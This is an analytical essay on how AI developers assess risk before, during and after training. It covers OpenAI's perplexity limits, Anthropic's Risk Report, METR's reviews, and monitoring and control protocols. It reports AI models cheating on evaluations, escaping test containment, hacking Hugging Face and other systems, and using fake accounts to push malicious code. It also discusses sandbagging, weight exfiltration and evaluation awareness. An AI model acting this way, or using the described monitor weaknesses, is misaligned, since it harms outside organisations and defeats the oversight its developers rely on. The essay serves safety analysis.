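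### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

OpenAI wants developers to agree on a limit tied more closely to ability. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) sets out the company's call for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published later, in November, its chief scientist proposes that developers measure progress towards such a point by comparing their models' **perplexity**, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones.

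OpenAI published the log-perplexity, or loss, of its own models. It fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). As loss fell, the models first became fluent in conversation, then reached expert level in cybersecurity, and most recently produced results on open problems in mathematics.

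Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the central passage of OpenAI's proposal. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to commit to a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to exceed it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One such milestone would be a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which developers check the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Further limits would follow the first.

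Eight days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, adopted the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, though the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards are adequate. Altman and Brockman argue that all developers must follow the same rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind. They say OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped its closed training environment, and that the pause hurt the company's competitive position (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

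Perplexity is useful for assessment before training because developers can forecast it better than anything else in the chain from computing power to harm. A company could tell, before spending the money, whether a planned run was likely to cross a limit set on perplexity. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that loss is good for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve there in reply to OpenAI's, but sees drawbacks in using loss as the basis for a limit.

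The most serious drawback is that the limit would not cover post-training. According to Lorica's summary, Anthropic is concerned that developers would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems. Ivanov estimates that a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, if the results for open-weight models carry over. The slowdown may be smaller still, since developers would move staff and computing power to whatever the cap didn't cover. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, find it plausible that today's pre-trained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They still support the proposal because an incomplete limit would slow progress and developers could add other limits to it.

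Comparing models from different companies is an easier problem. Developers divide text into tokens differently, and a model that splits words into more pieces gets a lower loss per token without predicting the text any better. If the total loss on a short phrase is 1.5, a model that divides the phrase into two tokens scores 0.75 per token, and one that divides it into three scores 0.5. Davidmanheim notes that this would make Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit than OpenAI's. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this is easy, and Ivanov did so for all 19 models. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared set of texts for measuring every company's models.

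A developer could also cheat, for example by training a model never to produce the letter Z. The model would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would catch this immediately, but Larsen and colleagues expect subtler tricks, and some changes to training would be hard to classify as cheating. They want auditors to read the training code and data, and perhaps to train the model briefly to reveal any abilities the developer had hidden.

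Meanwhile, researchers would go on finding better training methods without using them in large runs. If the limit lapsed, or someone stole the methods, progress could jump. Larsen and colleagues reply that nearly every way of slowing AI creates this risk, and that the delay is still worthwhile unless the harm from the later jump outweighs the benefit of the extra time. They would prefer a version of the limit that also restricts research into pre-training methods.

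Perplexity is also a poor guide to which dangers to prepare for. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that if a model of a common type predicts some sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another sequence that it gets wrong despite very low perplexity. The proof concerns individual sequences, so it does not overturn the broad link between average loss and ability. But a developer whose model is approaching 0.70 would know only that something new might appear, and would still need separate tests for biology, cyberattacks and loss of control.

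Constantin points out that OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. OpenAI could answer much of this by publishing a number and naming an auditor. Zach Stein-Perlman raises a harder objection in a comment on Davidmanheim's post. He says that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming after a pause is safe, or is likely to find out soon, so he would rather cap computing power or delay deployment. Under OpenAI's scheme, a developer that reached the limit without such evidence would have to wait indefinitely or proceed on weaker evidence than the rule was meant to require.

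## Assessing risk while a model is being trained and tested

Once training starts, the developer can test the model itself instead of relying on forecasts. Staff regularly save a copy of the unfinished weights, called a checkpoint, and run tests on it. They should be able to judge from the results whether the model is nearing an ability that calls for stronger safeguards, and whether they can safely keep training and testing it in its current environment. Neglect of that environment led to a serious accident at OpenAI in July 2026.

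### When to test

Developers can time their tests by computing power, by the calendar or by the results of cheaper tests. OpenAI's first policy on dangerous capabilities, from 2023, used computing power. According to *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a forum post about the draft, the company planned to test at least every time a model's effective compute doubled. Anthropic set a wider interval, a fourfold increase in effective compute.

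If a run uses computing power at a steady rate, the last test before the end could come as early as halfway through under the doubling rule, or a quarter of the way through under the fourfold rule. In a four-month run, that leaves up to two months without a scheduled test under the doubling rule and up to three under the fourfold rule. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* favoured the shorter interval because in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, had emerged over a fivefold increase in compute, so a dangerous change might happen within a threefold increase. One example can't establish how quickly a dangerous ability would develop, but it is a reason not to rely on the fourfold interval alone.

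Assessment rules based on time catch gains that rules based on compute miss, but several months between assessments can be too long. The training runs behind the July accident began in May and June, and OpenAI staff saw warning signs before the end of May.

Developers can run cheap automated tests far more often than fuller ones. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are less advanced than the leading ones, starts with low-cost tests and moves to fuller ones when a model passes set thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum advises choosing tests that track broad ability and that models have not yet mastered, since a test on which every model scores near 100% cannot show a jump in ability.

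If a cheap test shows a jump, testers may turn to a *bottleneck assessment*, which checks whether the model can supply a specific skill, such as laboratory technique, whose absence experts think holds attackers back. If it can, they may run a *threat simulation*, in which people attempt much of a harmless version of the attack, with and without the model's help. These simulations give stronger evidence about real harm, but they are slow. The virus trial by Hong and colleagues gave participants eight weeks, and few developers would hold up a training run for that long. So a developer that wants such evidence during training has to start collecting it on an earlier model.

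### Drawing out the model's ability

Testing a checkpoint can underestimate the final model's abilities. A base model may respond to an exam question by writing more exam questions, which reveals little about whether it knows the answer. The Frontier Model Forum therefore warns that a benchmark may be uninformative before fine-tuning. Testers can compensate by fine-tuning a copy, giving it tools and time, and asking each question in several ways. They also need to check whether the model failed a question because it lacked the ability or because it refused to answer. OpenAI's 2023 draft went further by having testers train a copy to be good at the dangerous task, then test it with and without safeguards.

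Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, argues that no team can draw out a model's abilities as fully as internet users will after release, so developers should set their thresholds lower to allow for what testers miss. For example, if a 50% success rate is dangerous, and users of earlier models typically achieved rates 20 percentage points higher than testers had, the developer should act when its own testers reach 30%.

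A checkpoint can also make the final product look more dangerous than it will be, because it may lack later safety training and the protections that surround a released model. After the July accident, OpenAI tested whether models facing very hard tasks would try to compromise the security systems around them. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that a released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56% of tests when it ran without its usual safeguards. In related experiments, adding the instructions and software from OpenAI's commercial products could cut such behaviour more than a hundredfold. Using the 56% figure to predict what customers would experience would therefore greatly overstate the risk, but the figure is relevant to the laboratory, where the model may be running without safeguards.

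Developers have good reasons to switch safeguards off during testing. A filter that blocks requests for cyberattacks would stop testers from finding out whether the model can carry them out, and a thief who stole the weights could run the model without the filter. But the settings that reveal the most ability also make an accident more likely. In the July tests, OpenAI disabled its cybersecurity filters and let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow. The tests had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says that agents were more likely to go out of bounds as the tasks got harder and the agents worked for longer.

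Any policy that matches safeguards to ability is also circular, because staff must choose the protections for a test before they learn from it how capable the model is. If they rely on their last estimate, the protections will be least adequate when the model has improved more than anyone expected. They should plan for the upper end of the forecast, as they should when choosing security before training.

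### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models left their test environment and compromised outside systems, mostly those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concludes that a main cause was that the models tried to cheat on a cybersecurity evaluation by finding the solutions elsewhere.

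The company has published a detailed record of events but little about how its staff reasoned. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critical commentary, singles out this omission. Outsiders therefore cannot be sure how severe or likely the staff thought any harm would be, but they can infer what the staff would have had to believe for each decision to make sense.

OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning and actions, but it did not run them on these evaluations. It used them mainly on internal deployments and large training runs, which it thought were riskiest. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In effect, OpenAI assumed that an escape was very unlikely, and then did not run the monitors that could have shown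 this assumption was wrong.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favourable, because the company improved its monitors' ability to detect this kind of behaviour after studying the breach. Still, a rule requiring monitors to be running whenever a model is tested without safeguards would have helped, even though staff had misjudged the model.

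In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet, which OpenAI had not allowed. The leaders who handled the later problems did not grasp the significance of those messages. The behaviour was evidence that models could get past their restrictions, and the harm from that could be far more severe than a spoiled test score. If the team thought of it only as cheating on a test, it would have seemed a minor problem, however often it happened.

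The team would not have had to decide between these readings if a rule had required them to stop the run after any internet use from a closed test and report it to the head of security the same day. OpenAI later found that out-of-bounds behaviour had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had sometimes rewarded it. A checkpoint assessment could have caught this during the run if it had measured how often the model broke its limits as well as what it could do.

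On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to agents in an evaluation. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. The breach of Hugging Face began two weeks later.

Staff could have compared the cost of a pause with the possible loss. Pausing is worthwhile if:

chance of serious harm if the test continues > cost of pausing ÷ size of the loss

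Suppose a pause would cost $500,000 in idle computers and delay, and a breach of another company would cost $100 million. Letting the test run then makes sense only if the chance of a breach is below 0.5%. Such confidence would have been hard to justify when the agents were already doing things nobody had authorised. More likely, staff assumed that any damage would stay inside OpenAI, which would make the loss in the calculation much smaller.

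A better rule would require a pause unless someone can show the alert is false. This rule would have stopped the evaluation on 27 June, because the responders had already confirmed the activity was real.

**5 to 7 July.** After an internal service failed, responders found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, repaired the weaknesses it had found and resumed cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day. Staff could justify restarting only if they believed the repairs had made a repeat unlikely. Repairs often prevent an ordinary software fault from recurring, but here the danger came from a model that could look for new weaknesses, and the repairs did not change the model.

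The restart was probably the clearest chance to prevent the breach. A suitable rule would require someone outside the testing team to treat any restart as a new decision. That person would have to raise the estimate of the model's ability based on what it had just done, and approve the test only if the protections matched the new estimate.

Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. An alert led OpenAI to begin stopping the evaluation on 19 July. It linked its agents to the breach on 20 July and disclosed its involvement on 21 July. Its staff seem to have given little weight to the possibility that their own test was the source. If they had paused all tests without safeguards on 17 July while they checked, it would have been too late to protect Hugging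 Face, but agents would not have gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own infrastructure two days later.

### Whether OpenAI's policy already required a pause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards required at each. A model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems. It also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. Models at this level need safeguards during development as well as before release.

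Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*, reported that some outside experts thought the escaped models might have reached the "Critical" level, in which case OpenAI should have paused their development. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High". It later said that Astra, which was not involved in the incident, was the first model it had designated "Critical".

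It is arguable whether the incident meets the definition. The agents broke into only a few companies, while the definition requires defeating "many" critical systems. They also worked together, while the policy describes the abilities of a single model. But OpenAI's technical report says the incident demonstrated successful attacks on hardened production environments, which comes close to the second condition. The experts' case is strong enough that OpenAI should at least have published its reasons for rating the research model as it did.

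The research model may also have fallen into a gap between policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) applies its formal risk process to released models, but only "in some cases" to internal ones. A developer that uses release plans to decide which models to assess will tend to miss a model like this, which was dangerous during testing even though it was never intended for customers.

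### Pauses and monitoring

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model by 25 July. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and paused any work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It confirmed the designation on 1 September. OpenAI was right to act once it could not rule out the Critical level, because waiting for confirmation would have meant more weeks of testing under protections that might have been too weak.

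The new monitoring works in stages. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more compute. The second stage is needed to filter out false alarms. Hypothetically, if ten of a million agent sessions in a day are dangerous, and a detector catches nine of them but also wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless sessions, staff would get about 1,000 false alarms along with the nine real ones. They would soon stop taking alarms seriously. A second check that dismissed 99% of the false alarms would leave about ten of them, few enough for staff to investigate properly.

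OpenAI estimates that monitoring inference, the running of a model to produce outputs, adds roughly 20% to the compute that inference uses. This percentage applies only to inference, so Constantin overstates it by calling it a fifth of the machine. If inference took up half of a training run's compute, monitoring would add about 10% to the total. That would still be a large expense for a run costing hundreds of millions of dollars, though a two-week stoppage may cost more.

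The system is meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The activity could therefore continue for up to an hour after detection, which is a long time for a group of fast agents.

OpenAI has tried to shorten the delay. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for research, internal use and release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI now trains models offline, work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

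In September OpenAI paused training again after an escape from a closed training environment, which Altman and Brockman later described. In October OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* discussed resuming with stronger defences. The second pause shows that the company had become more willing to stop, but also that it had restarted with inadequate containment despite the August measures.

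Better behaviour by the model may also help. In the test that GPT-5.6 Sol failed 56% of the time, Astra made no attempts to compromise the surrounding systems. That is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test around an incident it already understood, and a model could also make fewer attempts because it recognises that it is being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness. Relaxing containment because of this result would be risky.

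Anthropic says its guardrails prevent the behaviour that forced OpenAI to pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But in the weeks after the incident, both Anthropic and Meta said their own models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing, so Anthropic's claim needs more evidence than its own assurance.

OpenAI also promised to revise the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023, to cover training and deployment together. As of early December 2026, the company appears not to have published a successor to the April 2025 version. Its newer practices are spread across blog posts, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell which are firm commitments.

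### Safety cases for training

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, sets out the main guidelines:

- The case covers how training discourages bad behaviour, how the developer contains the model, and how it monitors the run.
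- Another member of staff writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the case and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team must reply.
- Senior reviewers, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run.
- The run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.
- Senior staff in charge of the run answer for the safety case and for any incident, including in their performance reviews.
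- If a new finding, such as a security flaw, could undermine the case, a plan for pausing every affected run takes effect.

凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) adds that developers should be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model's outputs, for example to create training data or to grade other models. Otherwise the misaligned behavior could spread to other models even after the developer has shut the original one down.

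OpenAI says it is putting these guidelines into practice and expects to revise them. The automatic pause would not have helped in June, because it applies to alerts that nobody acknowledges, and staff responded to the 27 June alert but let the evaluation continue. The 30-minute rule would have stopped the evaluation. The last item on the list might have stopped it too, since the alert was evidence against any claim that the test environment could contain the model.

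Individual vetoes make it easier to stop a run. Suppose three reviewers each have an independent 50% chance of spotting a serious flaw. If any one of them can stop the run, the chance of stopping it is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, compared with 50% if two must agree. But individual vetoes also cause more unnecessary stops. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 10% of sound runs, individual vetoes would block 27% of them, and a majority rule only about 3%. The benefit is smaller in practice, because the reviewers read the same documents and work for the same company, so they are likely to miss the same things.

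The dissent report could correct for this if its author feels free to be blunt. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, one of whom had co-led its safety-case programme. Their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, says that the way the company handled their dismissal made former colleagues afraid to speak. Accounts of the dismissals differ, and the three are not neutral. But if staff believe they could lose their jobs for criticising the company, they will leave the most serious objections out of a dissent report, and reviewers who see only mild criticism may approve a run they should have stopped.

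It is unclear whether anyone can write a rigorous safety case for a model that is still changing. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments about deploying a system in a particular context, but a training run comes before deployment. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that new and complex behaviour at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

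A developer can make assessing risk during training easier by basing the safety argument mainly on the model's environment, because the network, the monitors and the ability to stop the run can stay fixed while the model learns. But an environment that contains one model may not contain a stronger one. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from an environment that the company had tested and validated.

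The most defensible safety case would therefore cover only training up to the next checkpoint. It would state the highest level of ability the developer had tested the containment against, and would no longer apply if the model exceeded that level or broke a restriction. A model might still gain an unexpected ability between checkpoints, so the monitors and automatic stops would have to work even if the safety case was wrong.

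## Assessing a model before internal use and before release

After training, a developer decides whether to let its own staff use the model and, usually some weeks later, whether to release it to customers. Each decision needs its own assessment because the dangers differ. Internal use gives a model access to systems few customers could reach. It may write the code that trains the next model, run safety experiments or repair the company's security systems. Release usually gives it less access but far more users, some of whom will try to misuse it.

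Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a model tampers with its work once in every ten million sessions. Staff run five million sessions a year, and each case costs $1 billion because it spoils a later model. Customers run ten billion sessions, and each case costs $10,000:

Internal use: 0.5 × $1 billion = $500 million a year
Release: 1,000 × $10,000 = $10 million a year

Dangerous medical advice is a greater worry after release than during internal use, because engineers rarely ask a coding assistant about drug doses. When Anthropic assessed its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5, it found that some of their responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm had got worse. This is a serious problem in a public product, but a minor one if only a research team uses the model.

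An assessor also has less evidence before internal use, since nobody has yet worked with the model. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* gives the example of Anthropic's "Model 2", which the company reviewed before staff could use it widely. The review was much shorter than a full risk assessment, consisted mainly of discussions among senior staff, and relied mostly on tests of earlier checkpoints. Anthropic then began with limited use where it had better controls. Mowshowitz welcomes the review but suggests that the main assessment should perhaps come before internal use, if internal use poses the greatest danger.

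Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, although it appears to be stronger than any model the company was then selling. An assessment tied to release would not cover it or OpenAI's research model. Formal rules on internal use are still limited. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays AI-safety advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework" contains no binding provisions on internal use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

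### How Anthropic defines the risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is the fullest public example of an assessment that covers internal use. The company published the 186-page report on 14 August, and it describes the models Anthropic had on 15 July. It covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment section has the most formal argument and focuses on Mythos 5 and Model 2.

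Anthropic calls a computation misaligned if it could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's "constitution" (the company's statement of how its models should behave). Honest mistakes do not count. The risk is the total expected catastrophic harm from these computations, after subtracting the harm that safeguards prevent.

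Anthropic splits the total into three parts:

Total risk = covered pathways + uncovered pathways + deliberately engineered misalignment

The covered part is misalignment that arises unintentionally and does harm by one of eight routes. The model could:

- hold back effort across safety research (known as sandbagging), or undermine particular safety projects;
- plant hidden flaws in code, or poison training data, to help future misaligned models;
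- copy its own weights to outside computers, or run unnoticed on the company's own;
- undermine research at other AI developers, or decisions in major governments.

Uncovered pathways are any other routes by which unintended misalignment could cause a catastrophe. Misalignment is engineered if a person or an AI system introduced it on purpose.

Anthropic divides the covered part again. Misalignment is *known* if the company has reason to think it exists, for example because staff have seen it. Unknown misalignment may be *pervasive*, which means it would show up across a wide range of inputs and so probably during testing, or *context-dependent*, which means it appears only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. The company treats each type as a product of three factors:

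chance that the misalignment exists × harm it would cause × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic rates these factors in words and supports the ratings with a series of numbered claims:

| Type of misalignment | Chance it exists | Harm it would cause | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | Not rated | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
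| Unknown, context-dependent | Low, rated together with harm (Claim 4) | | Low (Claim 5) |

It also rates the risk from uncovered pathways (Claim 7) and from engineered misalignment (Claim 8) as low.

The formulas are true by definition, as Mowshowitz points out, so their results depend on the ratings. Ratings given in words are hard to multiply because the same word can stand for very different probabilities. If "low" means 10%, then high × low × low is about 1%. If it means 1%, the product is about 0.01%. A numerical risk model would at least show which values were chosen, though they might be no better founded.

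The missing rating for pervasive misalignment also matters, because a model misaligned in nearly everything it did could cause enormous harm. Even a very low chance of this might add more to the total risk than all the misbehaviour staff have already seen.

Anthropic addresses the possibility of other pathways by saying that its staff thought hard about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe and found these eight. Mowshowitz objects that a company that has prepared for eight particular dangers learns little about how it would cope with a ninth. He considers much of the harm in the Hugging Face incident incidental, including the damage to OpenAI's training process, and that harm fits the eight pathways poorly. His objection seems right. A better check would be to ask outsiders to propose pathways that Anthropic had not considered, and then see whether its existing safeguards would have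 dealt with them.

Anthropic argues that a saboteur trying to engineer misalignment would struggle to get an effective hidden flaw past the company's checks, and that few people would want to cause a catastrophe. But someone could plant a flaw for a limited purpose, such as spying, and cause much worse damage than they intended.

### What the total depends on

Claim 1, that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", is the most important, although it does not appear in the table. Covert capabilities are the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight the company uses to assess and control its models. Much of the rest follows the same reasoning. Staff have not seen dangerous misalignment, and a model that could not hide it would have shown some sign of it, so the models probably don't have it.

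Claim 5, for example, relies partly on the argument that a misaligned model would probably need many attempts to do serious damage, and staff need to catch only one. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of detection, the chance of catching at least one of twenty is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. If the model can tell which attempts would go unseen and makes only those, the chance falls to almost zero. The argument is also weak when a single success is irreversible, as when a model copies its weights out of the company. Anthropic argues that case separately.

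Failure of Claim 1 would therefore raise several factors at once. The numbers below are invented, in arbitrary units of harm, because Anthropic gives none:

| Type of misalignment | Claim 1 is true | Claim 1 is false |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 1 × 100 × 0.1 = 10 | 1 × 100 × 0.5 = 50 |
| Unknown, pervasive | 0.01 × 10,000 × 0.4 = 40 | 0.1 × 10,000 × 0.9 = 900 |
| Unknown, context-dependent | 0.1 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 10 | 0.3 × 1,000 × 0.7 = 210 |
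| **Total** | **60** | **1,160** |

No single factor rises more than tenfold, but the total rises nineteenfold. If Claim 1 has a 10% chance of being false, the expected harm is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 1,160 = 170, nearly three times the 60 that a company would estimate by assuming the claim is true. About two-thirds of that harm comes from the case where the claim is false, so an assessor with limited time should probably spend most of it on Claim 1.

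Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 did, and lists among the report's limitations that models may have stronger covert abilities than it believes. Its evidence comes from tests in which models did badly at reasoning without writing it down, leaving things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and picking the right moment to misbehave. But a model with strong covert abilities might hide them in these tests. Mowshowitz still thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now. That seems reasonable, since for the claim to be false, a model would have to have become good at several kinds of concealment before anyone caught it being mediocre at them.

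A simpler reason for doubt is that staff can miss behaviour that no model is hiding. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. An outside firm that built the tests had mistakenly left them connected to the internet, and the models had been told they were in a simulation. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts after events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. The scan missed another set of transcripts, and the fourth case, from January, came to light in August only because staff were gathering material for METR.

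Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, which is reassuring about the past. But for months it had seen no such behaviour partly because nobody had looked, and the same may be true of other things it says it has not seen.

### From "very low" to "low"

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from the models of summer 2025 to be "very low, but not fully negligible". In a broader report in February 2026, Anthropic again rated the risk from misalignment as very low. In August it raised the rating to low, citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

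The company thought its claims probably still supported a risk estimate of "very low", but it chose "low" because it had become less certain of them. This is a legitimate reason to raise an estimate of risk. If an assessor learns that it was wrong about one thing, it may be wrong about others, and most of the expected loss from catastrophic harm lies in the cases where the assessor is wrong.

Anthropic could not consistently have rated the total risk "very low", though, because it had rated one part of that risk, engineered misalignment, as low, and a total cannot be smaller than one of its parts. Mowshowitz noticed this and would lean towards "medium" because he doubts several of the claims. He adds that nobody has strictly defined the difference between these words, so the conclusion is partly a matter of judgement. Anthropic could fix this by attaching a rough range to each word, such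 as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 a year for "low". Readers could then tell whether a new rating reflected a change in the evidence or in how the company uses the word. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separately addresses what level of risk the company may accept.

The August rating also left out important evidence. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported problems in a test of Mythos 5's hacking ability. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters Anthropic puts on its general products. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports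 that in one run the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

Anthropic had not examined the transcripts when it published the Risk Report ten days later, but it still rated the harm from known misalignment as low. It did so partly because it thought its models were doing little worse than trying too hard at their assigned tasks. Nine bad runs in 43 do not refute that, because the model was still trying to win the test, but they are directly relevant to how far a model will go. Anthropic could have left the rating provisional until it published its own analysis on 23 October.

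In the part of the report on chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic also retroactively raised a February rating from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in safeguards that Anthropic disclosed in the same part. A verbal rating can be outdated or wrong when it is published, so readers need to know the facts behind it.

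### METR's reviews

METR has reviewed Anthropic's assessments since the 2025 pilot, and gave its opinion of the August report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They relied much less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

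The reason for the rating matters as much as the rating itself, because good safeguards might also work on next year's model, but limited ability is temporary. METR's agreement is therefore very weak evidence about any model stronger than those of July.

METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one, and, based on unpublished examples, it thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could still agree that the risk was low, just as a doctor may think a lump is probably harmless but find the scan too blurred to rule out cancer. For a catastrophic harm, an assessor needs to report both the best guess and how much worse the truth could be, because a single word like "low" conveys only the best guess.

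A model's ability to cause a catastrophe is becoming hard to measure. Before the release of Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but based this view partly on past trends and information from Anthropic. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) had ten working days of access with the model's reasoning visible, scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one member of Anthropic's staff. METR's own testing only supplemented this material. An outside check before release therefore now depends heavily on what the developer chooses to disclose.

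Earlier reviews had led to changes. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, then looked at a revised version that Anthropic expected to publish. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February rating of "very low" for the risk from automated research. METR explained that the company had relied on uncalibrated surveys and that AI could greatly speed up research well before it automated all of it. METR expected Anthropic to revise this text too.

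The dispute about automated research continued in November with METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress due to automation. Anthropic had concluded that they had not. A model can cross this threshold while the risk is still low, because an early warning is meant to prompt action before the danger arrives.

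The terms of these reviews limit what the public can learn from them. The October review was "relatively lightweight" and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing. In November METR had far more access, but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. As a result, outsiders were less able to check METR's reasoning in November than in October.

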